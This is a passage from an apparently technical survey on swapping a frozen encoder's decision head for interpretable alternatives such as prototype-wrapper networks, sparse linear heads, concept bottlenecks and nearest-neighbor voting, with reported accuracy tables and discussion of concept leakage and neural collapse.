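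$$a'_i = \sum_j W'_{i,j}\; s(z_{i,j}, p_{i,j})$$

Suppose steering runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and the right-turn prototype has a weight of +1 and the left-turn prototype a weight of −1. If the current state is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the right-turn prototype and 4 from the left-turn one, the similarities are about 1.10 and 0.22. The steering value is then 1.10 − 0.22 = 0.88, a fairly hard right. A reviewer can follow all of this except how the projections produced the distances.

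Training adjusts only the projections $h_{i,j}$. The engineer runs the original policy, records its actions, and trains the projections until the new head produces the same actions. This is distillation, so the new head copies the old head's behavior, including its flaws. The method still counts as a head swap because the old head is not used once the system is running.

Kenny and colleagues report that the wrapper does not worsen performance. Borzillo and colleagues compared it with the original policies on two games, running 30 episodes for each of 15 random seeds. In Car Racing, where the policy earns reward for driving fast without leaving the road, the wrapped policy scored 218.6 and the original 218.4. In Pong, the wrapped policy scored 10.7 and the original 11.9, a drop of about a tenth. The claim by Kenny and colleagues therefore holds for Car Racing but is slightly overstated for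 Pong.

The reward also doesn't capture every difference between the two policies. In Pong, the wrapped policy chose the same action as the original 88.9% of the time. Many of the differences probably don't matter, since there is more than one way to reach a ball. But a team that has tested the original policy for safety can't assume that the results hold for the wrapped one, even if the two earn the same reward.

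In a user study by Kenny and colleagues, people calibrated their trust better and performed better with PW-Nets than with standard explanation methods or unexplained policies.

Two other methods use prototypes with policies but don't replace a trained policy's head. ProtoX trains a separate encoder and a set of prototypes to imitate a policy from recordings of its behavior. The original policy keeps making the decisions, and ProtoX explains them. *This State Looks Like That*, a 2026 paper, describes a policy that learns its prototypes during training. It reports the same performance as the standard version of the training algorithm, so the method is useful to someone building a new policy, but not to someone who already has one.

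### The same design for energy storage

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2023) applies the design outside games, to a solar power plant that stores energy in both batteries and hydrogen. Each hour, the policy decides how much to charge or discharge each store to profit from changes in the electricity price. The researchers attached a prototype-based network to a pretrained policy, with reference situations that people designed.

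The decision depends on more than the price. Discharging a battery from 70% to empty wears it out more than discharging the same amount of energy from full to 30%. Starting up the hydrogen equipment adds a cost, and the device that makes hydrogen can't run at the same time as the fuel cells that consume it. Prototypes are appealing here because an operator could check a decision against a reference situation such as "cheap power, nearly empty battery" far more easily than against the weights of a network. Xiong and colleagues found the design effective in comparisons with opaque models across four configurations of equipment. But a prototype for this task has to capture the state of the equipment as well as the market, so a person can't pick good examples by price alone.

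### Choosing the prototypes automatically

Picking reference situations by hand works for a driving game because anyone can recognize a left turn, but not for a simulated humanoid that learns to stand up using 17 joint controls. Each of the humanoid's states is a long list of physical measurements, with no picture to look at.

Training can find the prototypes instead, as it does in ProtoPNet. Borzillo and colleagues first tried a version of PW-Net that learned its prototypes and output weights and used a single shared projection. It scored 112 in Car Racing, about half of the original policy's reward. They then designed Shared-PW-Net. For each action, it groups the states in which the original policy took that action and starts its prototypes at the centers of those groups. Training then adjusts the prototypes and, after the first ten passes through the data, replaces each one with the nearest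 real state every two passes. Shared-PW-Net scored 219.4 in Car Racing and 13.0 in Pong, slightly above the original policy in both.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, select the prototypes first and then train an ordinary PW-Net around them. Their method runs the original policy, records the representation and action at each step, and groups the states by action. When the policy sets several controls at once, the strongest one determines the group. A one-layer network then maps each representation to 50 numbers. Each action has one movable point in this new space, and training pulls the action's own states toward the point and pushes other states away. A second training term preserves the local shape of the data, which keeps the network from separating neighboring states just to form cleaner groups. After training,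 the real state nearest to each point becomes the prototype for that action, so each action has exactly one.

The table gives the average reward on six tasks. Higher is better, including for Acrobot, where the numbers are negative.

| Task | Original policy | PW-Net | Automatic selection | Who chose PW-Net's prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.6 | 220.7 | 220.9 | People |
| Pong | 12.1 | 10.7 | 15.0 | People |
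| Bipedal Walker | 312.3 | 308.3 | 312.1 | A fixed rule |
| Lunar Lander | 214.8 | 216.4 | 218.0 | A fixed rule |
| Acrobot | −85.5 | −84.7 | −83.1 | A fixed rule |
| Humanoid Standup | 74,931 | 74,980 | 75,113 | A fixed rule |

Only the first two rows compare automatic selection with human choices. The two tie in Car Racing, and automatic selection has a large lead in Pong. But Vamshi and Yang could not recreate the human choices, so they took the PW-Net figures for both games from the 2023 work and ran their own method separately. Some of the gap may come from differences between the experiments. On the other four tasks, nobody picked the baseline's prototypes by eye, and most of the differences are within the variation between runs. The table does show that automatic selection reduces reward little, if at all.

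Prototypes chosen automatically may be slightly less clear than those chosen by people. When people rated how well each picture in Car Racing represented its action, they slightly preferred the human-chosen prototypes for every action except accelerating, where the ratings were about equal. Even so, people who saw the automatically chosen prototypes anticipated the car's failures better than people who saw no explanation.

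Kenny has since moved away from example situations for driving. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (MIT News, 2026) describes a later system that makes the planner decide through named concepts such as "close to cyclist". Kenny and colleagues tested it on a real robotaxi.

### Does it matter what the prototypes are?

If examples chosen by a person earn the same reward as examples chosen by an algorithm, perhaps the particular examples don't matter much and the reward depends mostly on the trained layer. That would be bad for oversight, because a reviewer who sees "this looks like the left-turn example" naturally assumes that something about the example explains the decision.

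Tao, Won and Choi (2026), in *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?*, tested this for object recognition by giving a head the wrong prototypes. Their system identifies objects in photographs using a frozen DINOv2 encoder. Each object's prototype is a list of 45 numbers describing its shape, which they computed from a 3D scan and kept fixed during training. A small trained network converts the encoder's 1,536 numbers into 45, and the system picks the object whose prototype is closest in direction to those 45.

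Tao and colleagues compared the real prototypes with two kinds of fake ones. Random prototypes describe computer-generated blobs unrelated to the objects. Permuted prototypes are the real ones assigned to the wrong objects, so that a gear might get the shape of a screw. Permutation is the cleaner test because it changes only the pairing with objects, not the prototypes or the distances between them. For each version, they retrained the small network on the same labeled images. They also trained a linear probe with no prototypes. The table shows the percentage of photographs that each version identified correctly.

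| Objects | Real | Random | Permuted | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 industrial parts | 56.6 | 56.0 | 55.7 | 58.6 |
| 28 household objects | 45.9 | 42.9 | 43.1 | 43.3 |
| 18 gears, nuts and screws | 90.4 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 91.6 |

Guessing would get 4% to 6% right. A head that classifies gears by their resemblance to a screw does almost as well as one with the correct shapes, because the small network learned from the labels to map pictures of each object to wherever that object's prototype was, so the prototypes only had to differ from one another.

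The real prototypes did have a reliable advantage on the household objects, 2.8 points over the permuted ones, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 4.7. On the other two sets the difference could be chance. The advantage also did not appear with a second encoder, MetaCLIP, where the real prototypes scored 76.0% on the household objects and both kinds of fake about 78%. (That comparison used fewer runs, and the gap shrinks when the training seeds match.)

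Tao and colleagues then removed the trained layer and compared each new photograph's representation directly with each object's prototype, which was the average representation of that object's photographs. The system's decisions now depended on the content of the prototypes. Assigning the prototypes to the wrong objects reduced accuracy from 56.0% to 1.3% on the industrial parts, from 39.9% to 2.1% on the household objects, and from 80.3% to 1.0% on the gears, nuts and screws.

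Meaningful prototypes can also help when training changes the whole network. Tao and colleagues repeated the permutation on an image classifier whose fixed prototypes reflect how the classes relate in meaning, training every layer from scratch on 100 classes. Accuracy was 57.1% when prototypes were paired with the right classes and 50.0% when they were paired with the wrong ones. The right pairing therefore added about 7 points, but networks with the wrong pairing still did far better than guessing, which would get 1%.

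These results don't transfer directly to Prototype-Wrapper Networks (PW-Net), because Tao and colleagues' prototypes are shape descriptions, while PW-Net's are real situations that pass through the same encoder as the current state. A state identical to the left-turn example therefore gets the highest possible score for that prototype, whatever the projection has learned, so swapping the examples should do more damage in PW-Net. For states that don't match an example exactly, the projections have a lot of freedom to learn which differences count and which to ignore. Their training rewards them for reproducing the old policy's actions, whether or not a person would see a resemblance between the states.

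The test would be easy to run. An engineer would swap the output weights of the left-turn and right-turn examples, retrain the projections, and measure the reward and the agreement with the original policy. If both stayed high, the example would be working mainly as a label for the action. The explanation would still be faithful in the narrow sense, since the similarity score produced the decision, but the reviewer would learn almost nothing from the picture about why the policy chose that action. A team should run this test before it shows prototypes to reviewers as reasons.

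ProtoX partly addresses this problem. Ragodos and colleagues also place a trained linear map $A$ between the encoder and the prototypes, but they add a penalty, $\|A^\top A - I\|^2$, that is zero only when $A$ leaves all distances unchanged. The penalty limits how far training can distort the similarities captured by the encoder, but it allows some distortion because some is useful. In *Super Mario*, a pipe and a hole look nothing alike, but both require a jump. If the map could not bring them closer together, the model would need a separate prototype for each.

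The stricter remedy is to compare representations directly, with no trained layer, and accept lower accuracy. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, direct comparison with one average prototype per object scored about 3 points below the linear probe on the industrial parts and the household objects, and 11 points below it on the gears, nuts and screws. Taking the best match among all the reference photographs raised the score on the gears, nuts and screws to 90.1%, almost equal to the linear probe. But this is a nearest-neighbor head with $k=1$, and its reference set is no longer small enough for a person to review in advance.

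Direct comparison also depends heavily on how the reference photographs were taken. The reference photographs of the household objects showed each object cut out on a plain background, while the test photographs had clutter around it. When Tao and colleagues also cut out the objects in the test photographs, accuracy with the average prototypes rose from 39.9% to 83.2%. An engineer who picks clean, typical-looking examples because people recognize them easily may therefore pick examples that poorly match the system's inputs in use.

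## Sparse and concept-based heads: deciding by a short list of features

A team with no good examples to choose from can use a new head that is still a weighted sum of the frozen encoder's output features, but with most of the weights at zero. A reviewer then has perhaps 20 features to look at for each class instead of 2,048.

### Fitting a short linear head

Just keeping the old head's largest weights works badly, because the many small ones also matter. Wong and colleagues instead fit a new head with the elastic net, a statistical method that penalizes weights during training. For predicting a number $y$, it solves

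$$\min_{\beta,\,\beta_0}\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i)\cdot\beta+\beta_0-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2+\alpha\|\beta\|_1\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training cases, $\beta$ holds the weights and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The first term measures error, and minimizing it alone would give the weights that best fit the training data. The second term is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. $\|\beta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, $\|\beta\|_2^2$ is the sum of their squares, and $\alpha$ divides the penalty between the two. For classification, a classification loss replaces the squared error and the penalty stays the same.

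Only the absolute-size part produces zeros. If a single feature has mean 0, variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, then with $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 1$ its best weight is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If its covariance were 0.15, below the threshold of 0.2, its weight would be exactly 0. With the squared part alone ($\alpha = 0$), the two weights would be about 0.42 and 0.13, so the feature would stay in the sum in both cases. The squared part helps when several features carry nearly the same information, because the absolute part alone tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily.

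Wong and colleagues fit a series of heads, varying $\lambda$ from very large (all weights zero) to very small (nearly all weights in use). This takes hours on one graphics processor for ImageNet. They then picked the shortest head whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows the short head's accuracy using only its highest-weighted features, ten per class for images and five for text.

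| Task | Full head | Short head | Short head, top features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| Places-10 (ten kinds of scene) | 83.3 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 91.5 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Toxic comments | 83.3 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| Insulting comments | 72.7 | 77.1 | 75.8 |

The loss of six points on Places-10 partly reflects the selection rule, which accepts a drop of about that size to get a shorter list. A team that cares more about accuracy could pick a head with more features from the same series. The last column matters more for oversight. A list of the top five or ten reasons misrepresents the full head, but it accounts for nearly everything the short head does.

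### Can people use the short list?

Wong and colleagues also tried the short head in the test where annotators did little better than chance with the full head. They drew the five features at random from those the head used for a class, showed them as pictures, and did not tell annotators what the class was. Across 1,000 tasks, annotators with the short head picked the photograph with the highest model score 63.0% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the full head and 33.3% for guessing. The result held whether or not that photograph belonged to the class.

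This is good evidence that people can predict what a short head will do. But another experiment in the same study suggests that a short list could make it harder to judge whether a decision is right. Setting one feature to zero corrected over 30% of the short head's errors on ImageNet. Wong and colleagues showed annotators some of the misclassified images with two features, the top one for the wrong label and the top one for the right label, without naming either label. Annotators found the wrong label's feature in 71% of the images and called it the better match in 60%. A reviewer who doesn't know the right label might therefore find the wrong label's feature in the image and approve the mistake. The feature is still useful to a developer who knows the right label, because it can show, for example, that the model needs training pictures of maracas without red tips.

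### The toxicity case

Short heads have a stronger record of revealing faults that affect many decisions. Wong and colleagues examined two toxic-comment classifiers built on the language encoder BERT. The first, Toxic-BERT, treated mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity. Other researchers had trained the second, Debiased-BERT, to remove this bias.

Wong and colleagues gave each model a head that uses only a few features and made a word cloud for each feature from the words that activate it most. In Toxic-BERT, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the word clouds for features that count toward toxicity. Debiased-BERT's training reversed this bias instead of removing it. Such words no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the word clouds for features that count against it.

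To confirm this, they took comments that the short-headed model had correctly labeled toxic and added the word "christianity" at the end. This flipped the label to non-toxic 74.4% of the time. The original head labeled 62.2% of the same altered comments non-toxic, so the bias existed before the swap, although the swap seems to have made it somewhat worse. Finding the original bias in Toxic-BERT had required comments labeled by identity group. With the short head, they could spot the likely problem by reading the word clouds and confirm it with a simple edit to the comments.

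### Giving the features names

A person still has to work out what each feature stands for from pictures or word clouds, and some features have no clear meaning. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replace the encoder's features with concepts that people have named in advance, such as "stripes" or "snow". Their method leaves the encoder frozen:

1. For each concept, collect images that show it and images that don't. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use 50 pairs, which can come from a different dataset.
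2. Run these images through the encoder and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction that separates them is the concept's vector, $c_i$.
3. Score each new input on each concept by how far its representation extends in that direction:

$$s_i(x) = \frac{f(x)\cdot c_i}{\|c_i\|^2}$$

4. Train a sparse linear head that sees only these scores.

If the encoder is CLIP, which puts images and text in the same space, the vector for the word "stripes" can serve as $c_i$, so nobody has to collect images. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead extracts directions from the encoder's representations first, then has a multimodal model describe them.

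The original design, in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), trains the network itself to predict the concepts. This requires concept labels for the training data, but it predicts the concepts more accurately than linear probes on an ordinary finished network. In one comparison, the correlation between predicted and true concept values was 0.84 for the trained design and 0.72 for the probes. Replacing only the head of a finished network means relying on the less accurate predictions.

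The table shows how much Yuksekgonul and colleagues' swap reduces performance. The last column gives results with a "residual path", a second linear layer that takes the full representation as input. The first three rows give accuracy, and the skin lesion rows give the chance that a malignant lesion scores higher than a benign one, all as percentages.

| Task | Original head | Concepts only | Concepts and residual path |
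|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| Bird species | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Skin lesions | 96.3 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
| Skin lesions, second dataset | 82.1 | 73.6 | 80.1 |

The first skin lesion result is impressive because the head uses only eight concepts, such as "blue-whitish veil", which dermatologists also look for. On the second dataset, performance drops from 82.1 to 73.6, which is hard to describe as matching the original model, though Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the concepts do so there too. On CIFAR-100, the 170 concepts were too coarse to tell similar classes apart. Using 527 concepts from CLIP's text encoder instead raised accuracy from 52.0% to 60.0%.

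### Correcting a concept

Named concepts let a person correct the model in terms that both understand. Suppose a head distinguishes two sparrow species using yes-or-no concepts, and its score for "Savannah sparrow" is

$$z = 2\,(\text{striped chest}) + 0.5\,(\text{white throat}) - 1\,(\text{warm-colored eyebrow}) - 0.5$$

For one photograph, the system detects a white throat and a warm-colored eyebrow but misses the stripes on the chest. The score is 0 + 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = −1, which gives a probability of 0.27 for Savannah sparrow, so the system labels the bird a Le Conte's sparrow. A reviewer sees the stripes and changes "striped chest" from 0 to 1. The score becomes +1, the probability rises to 0.73 and the label changes to Savannah sparrow. This corrects only the one decision, because the concept detector is unchanged and could miss the stripes on the next bird.

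Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, gave 705 people tasks of this kind. One group distinguished these two sparrows and another looked for fraudulent emails. The model used a frozen encoder, six concepts and a linear head, and was right on 80% of the cases. On sparrows, people scored 73% alone, 79% when they saw the model's label, 82% when they also saw its concepts and 83% when they could change the concepts. On emails, the figures were 76%, 81%, 83% and 83%. The overall gains from adding concepts to the label could be due to chance.

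Participants tended to change the right concepts. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. But about a third of participants never changed anything. Those who did scored 86% on sparrows, significantly better than people who saw only the label, though they may already have been more careful. On emails, changing concepts did not improve accuracy. Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts such as "time pressure" are more open to interpretation than a striped chest.

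A person can also correct the head itself, which affects every later decision. In one of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' tests, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, so the head learned to treat "dog" as evidence for "table". A person can fix this by setting that weight to zero and scaling up the others to keep the same total. For example, weights of 3 for "dog", 2 for "wood" and 1 for "chair" would become 0, 4 and 2. Across ten such problems, zeroing the weight raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and rescaling raised it further to 75.0%, so most of the gain came from rescaling. Retraining the head on pictures without the misleading object gave 85.9%.

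People can find the concepts a model should not use, even when nobody tells them which ones those are. Thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers saw the ten highest-weighted concepts for a class and chose which to remove. They took 34 seconds per problem on average, and accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Removing the same number of concepts at random reduced it to 60.4%. Only eight of the thirty improved the model on all nine problems they tried, so a team should still test each edit before deploying it.

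### The leakage objection

All of this assumes that a concept's score measures the concept it is named after. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives a counterexample. A model had to decide whether handwritten digits were odd or even using scores for two concepts, "4" and "5", but the data contained no 4s or 5s. The scores still helped, since they were continuous rather than yes-or-no, and slight differences between them could carry information about other digits.

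Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines one form of it as

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. $\hat C_i$ is the model's score for a concept, $C_i$ is the true answer and $Y$ is the label. Leakage occurs when the score gives more information about the label than the true answer would. A score can also carry extra information about other concepts, and Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose a separate measure for each form.

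Leakage undermines both inspection and correction. If the "striped chest" score also encodes the bird's size, a reviewer who sees only the score's name gets the wrong reason for the decision. When the reviewer sets the score to 1, this also erases the information about size, so the label could change for reasons unrelated to stripes.

The problem is especially serious for head swaps. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) replaced the concept vectors with meaningless random ones. On CIFAR-100, real concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random ones. This is because, if the representations vary in only $m$ independent directions, $m$ random weighted sums give $m$ equations in $m$ unknowns, and a linear head can recover everything the encoder produced. With enough concepts, the new head can do whatever the old head did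 regardless of what the concepts are called, so high accuracy is not evidence that the names are right.

Names can also be wrong because of how the concepts were learned. Schmalwasser and colleagues built a test with simple colored shapes in which they knew every true concept and the correct rule for combining concepts into labels. They learned the concepts from visually different images, such as abstract patterns, and then trained a head on the scores. The system labeled every shape correctly, but accuracy fell to 21% when they replaced the trained head with the correct rule, because the trained head had been compensating for bad concepts. With concept labels from Grounding DINO, a model that detects objects from text descriptions, the same replacement cut accuracy from 100% to 4%, close to the roughly 3% expected from guessing. The damage comes from consistent errors, such as reporting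 a boat wherever there is water. Random errors cancel out, so randomly flipping a quarter of the true concept labels did almost no harm.

### Replies to the objection

One remedy is to convert every score to yes or no and train the head separately on true concept values. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data designed so that the concepts were useless for the task. Continuous scores still gave high accuracy, while yes-or-no scores lowered it to about 50%, as it should be with useless concepts. But the remedy greatly reduces accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments on bird species with only 22 concepts, a model built this way was right 47.6% of the time, while one that also had 500 unnamed features reached 73.3%.

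*Chat-CBM* (2025) replaces the linear head with a frozen language model that reads the names of the detected concepts. This prevents leakage through the scores, though it too performs worse when concepts are missing. Because there is no weighted sum, a reviewer can no longer recompute the decision by hand.

The residual path is a more common compromise. It accepts that the concepts are incomplete and adds a second term to the score:

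$$z = g(s(x)) + r(f(x))$$

Yuksekgonul and colleagues train the concept part $g$ first and freeze it, then train the residual part $r$ to make up what is missing. On CIFAR-100, adding $r$ raises accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, which recovers most of the lost accuracy. However, $r$ is an ordinary opaque head. It must have changed the label on at least 16% of the images to raise accuracy by 16 points, and the list of concepts does not explain those decisions. Edits also become less effective, because $r$ can still use information about the dog after someone has removed "dog" from the list. In the ten controlled problems, the best edit gained 5.6 points with $r$ and 9.4 without it, though the thirty volunteers' edits helped about equally in both cases. A team that uses $r$ can compute each label with and without it and tell the reviewer when the two differ.

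Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless and even necessary. The model with 500 unnamed features predicted the 22 concepts as well as the strict model did. On average, about 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species matched the strict model's, and the model responded well to corrections. Both results depended on an extra training term that rewards the model for getting the label right when its concept scores are replaced with the true values. Without the term, only two of the five largest weights matched, and corrections did not help.

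These results counter the claim that leakage always ruins corrections, but they are less convincing about whether a reviewer can inspect the model's decisions. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that a strict model with missing concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. But that model's concepts fully determine its label, so a reviewer can see when the decision leaves out things an expert would consider. When the sum also includes 500 unnamed features, the reviewer can't tell what else the decision depends on. Espinosa Zarlenga also trained the encoders, so the benefit of the extra term in a strict head swap is still unknown.

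### Text classifiers in 2025 and 2026

For text, concept-based classifiers are about as accurate as ordinary ones on standard benchmarks. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT propose concepts for each class and trained a language model to score them. Their classifier was 94.1% accurate on movie-review sentiment, compared with 94.6% for an ordinary fine-tuned model, and 98.1% accurate on Yelp reviews, compared with 97.8%. Removing the concept "overpriced" changed the prediction for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive, and a separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews did complain about price.

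However, some of this accuracy may come from using the class labels to set the concept scores for training. Sun and colleagues set a text's target score for a concept to zero whenever ChatGPT had proposed that concept for a class other than the text's own. A sports story about a team's finances would therefore get zero for every business concept. Without this step, accuracy on AG News, a dataset of news stories in four topics, was 90.1% instead of 94.5%. The method also retrains the encoder, so it changes more than the decision head.

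Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, come closer to one. They fine-tune an encoder for the task, freeze it, and train a concept-based head that reads several of its layers. On AG News this reached 95.1%, about the same as an ordinary fine-tuned model (94.8%). After training, a language model names each concept by summarizing the phrases that activate it. Deleting the ten concepts that most supported a decision lowered the predicted topic's probability by about 0.43, while deleting ten at random had almost no effect. This confirms that the head uses the concepts, but it doesn't show that their names are right.

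Another way to get readable features is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a representation as a few active entries from a large dictionary. A classifier that uses only a few of these entries can appear to outperform an ordinary probe. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), this advantage shrank in one set of experiments on the language model Gemma 2 when the ordinary probe could also use every word of the text, not just the last.

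Ranjbar and colleagues also tested their concept-based model on toxic comments, this time with a retrained encoder. Its F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) was 0.708, compared with 0.716 for an ordinary model. They then froze the model and trained only a small set of multipliers for the concepts, to make it less sensitive to identity words. Replacing one identity word with another now changed a comment's score about half as much as before, and F1 fell to 0.698. The model became better at ranking harmless comments that mention an identity group below toxic comments that don't. But it became worse at ranking toxic comments that mention a group above harmless ones that don't, a mild form of the fault that Wong and colleagues found in Debiased-BERT.

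## How much classification accuracy survives the swap

The sparse linear head cost about two points of accuracy on ImageNet, and the head with named concepts cost eighteen on CIFAR-100. Both figures describe only one part of what a model can do, which is to label images like those in its training data. A team that wants to know whether a swap preserves the model's capability has four things to measure:

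- accuracy on familiar inputs, which resemble the training data
- accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, such as drawings when the training data was photographs
- accuracy on new classes, or on finer ones than the encoder's training distinguished
- the storage and time that each decision needs

A head can do well on one of these and badly on another. On all four, there is more evidence about nearest-neighbor heads than about any other kind. With recent image encoders, they usually lose one to three points of accuracy on familiar images, but their results on unfamiliar images vary widely.

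### Familiar images

The fairest test compares two heads on the same frozen encoder, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 do this with a neighbor vote and a linear probe. *Perception Encoder* (2025) uses an encoder trained on captioned images, and *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) uses one trained without labels or captions. *Franca* (2025) gives figures for its own label-free encoder and for an earlier one, Web-SSL. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Growing to See*, trained encoders on ImageNet alone, using either DINOv3's method or a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

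The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent. The last two rows are older encoders. The figures for DINOv2 come from Geirhos and colleagues, and those for a ResNet-50 with its original softmax head come from *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022).

| Encoder | Neighbors | Linear head |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, largest version | 86.8 | 89.5 |
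| DINOv3, shortened training run | 84.6 | 87.2 |
| Franca, largest version | 83.0 | 86.0 |
| Web-SSL, giant version | 79.2 | 84.7 |
| DINOv3 method, ImageNet only | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| MAE method, ImageNet only | 31.4 | 60.3 |
| DINOv2, large version | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

A loss of two or three points is large relative to these models' error rates. With the Perception Encoder, the neighbor vote raises the error rate from 10.5% to 13.2%, or about a quarter more mistakes. With DINOv2, it makes about a fifth more. Geirhos and colleagues recovered some of DINOv2's loss under rank voting, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 84.1% by giving less weight to stored cases that had often contributed to wrong decisions.

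The MAE encoder is a warning against assuming that any good encoder will do. A linear head can find the few combinations of numbers that separate the classes and ignore the rest, while cosine distance counts every number in the representation. The MAE encoder seems to hold a lot of information about the classes without placing similar objects close together. (The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the linear head also received averages over image patches and the neighbor vote used only one summary vector. That is unlikely to explain a gap of 29 points, since the DINOv3-style encoder in the same study had a gap of about one.)

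An engineer can't choose an encoder for a neighbor vote by its accuracy with a linear head. Siméoni and colleagues trained the same kind of encoder on four collections of images. Moving from unfiltered web images to a collection balanced by clustering raised linear accuracy from 84.8% to 85.4% but lowered neighbor accuracy from 80.1% to 79.4%. A third collection, made of web images that resemble those in standard research datasets, gave 86.7% linear accuracy and 84.0% neighbor accuracy, a much smaller gap. This suggests that a neighbor vote benefits more than a linear head does when the encoder was trained on images like those in the task. A team with unusual images, such as X-rays of machine parts, may lose more accuracy in the swap than the ImageNet figures imply if it uses a general-purpose encoder.

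Replacing the decision head loses less accuracy on specialist images when the encoder has been trained on them. Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic accuracy of content-based dermatoscopic image retrieval with deep classification features*, trained a network on close-up photographs of skin lesions. For each new lesion, they then retrieved the 16 most similar stored images and took the most common diagnosis among them. This was about as accurate as the network's own diagnosis.

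### Why the loss can be small

For networks trained with labels, part of the explanation is neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers and kept going long after the networks labeled almost every training image correctly. They observed four changes during this late phase:

1. The representations of training images in the same class gather around their average, the class mean.
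2. The class means move apart until they all lie at the same distance from their common center, with the same angle between every pair.
3. The head's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
4. The head comes to choose whichever class has the nearest mean.

The fourth change follows from the others. Let $h$ be the representation and $\mu_c$ the mean of class $c$, both measured from the common center. The squared distance between them is

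$$\|h-\mu_c\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2\,h\cdot\mu_c + \|\mu_c\|^2$$

In the squared distance $\|h-\mu_c\|^2$, the term $\|h\|^2$ is the same for every class, and so is $\|\mu_c\|^2$, because the means are equally far from the center. The nearest class is therefore the one with the largest $h\cdot\mu_c$. If the head's weights are the same positive multiple of $\mu_c$ for every class and its constants are equal across classes, that class also gets the highest score. Replacing such a head with one average prototype per class would not change any decision. A neighbor vote would also give the same decisions, at least for inputs close to a class mean, because the stored cases around them all have the same label.

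Complete collapse would be bad for a reviewer. If all stored pictures of wrens had the same representation, they would be equally close to the query, and the head would have no basis for retrieving one over another. The reviewer would learn little from the displayed cases beyond the label.

In practice collapse is far from complete, especially on new images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that it often happens on the training images but not on test images. They also explain that its strongest form should not be expected on test images, because even a network trained on only ten images would have to send every new image to the mean of its correct class, which would reveal the best possible label. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* goes further and states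 that real networks, when inspected, do not appear to collapse to a single point per class. The softmax head and the nearest class mean should therefore agree on most familiar inputs, but a team still has to measure how often they differ.

Hui and colleagues found that more collapse on the training data went with worse representations for a new task, which matters when a team reuses an encoder. Suppose the original training treated two breeds of dog as one class. If that class collapsed to a point, no new head could tell the breeds apart. However, the review *Neural Collapse* (2022) reports theoretical results in which collapse helps with new classes, even when each has only a few examples, provided the encoder first learned from many classes with plenty of images in each. The two findings may be compatible. An encoder that has learned to separate a thousand kinds of object could well separate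 one more, yet be unable to split a kind it was trained to treat as one.

Neural collapse can't directly explain the results for DINOv2 or DINOv3, which learned without class labels. A more general account comes from Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*. They consider a problem with two labels, an encoder that produces $d$ numbers, and a memory of $n$ cases from which $k$ neighbors vote. They compare the vote's expected error with the lowest error that any classifier could achieve from the raw input, and prove that the difference is at most on the order of

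$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} + L\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d} + \sqrt[4]{\mathcal{E}}$$

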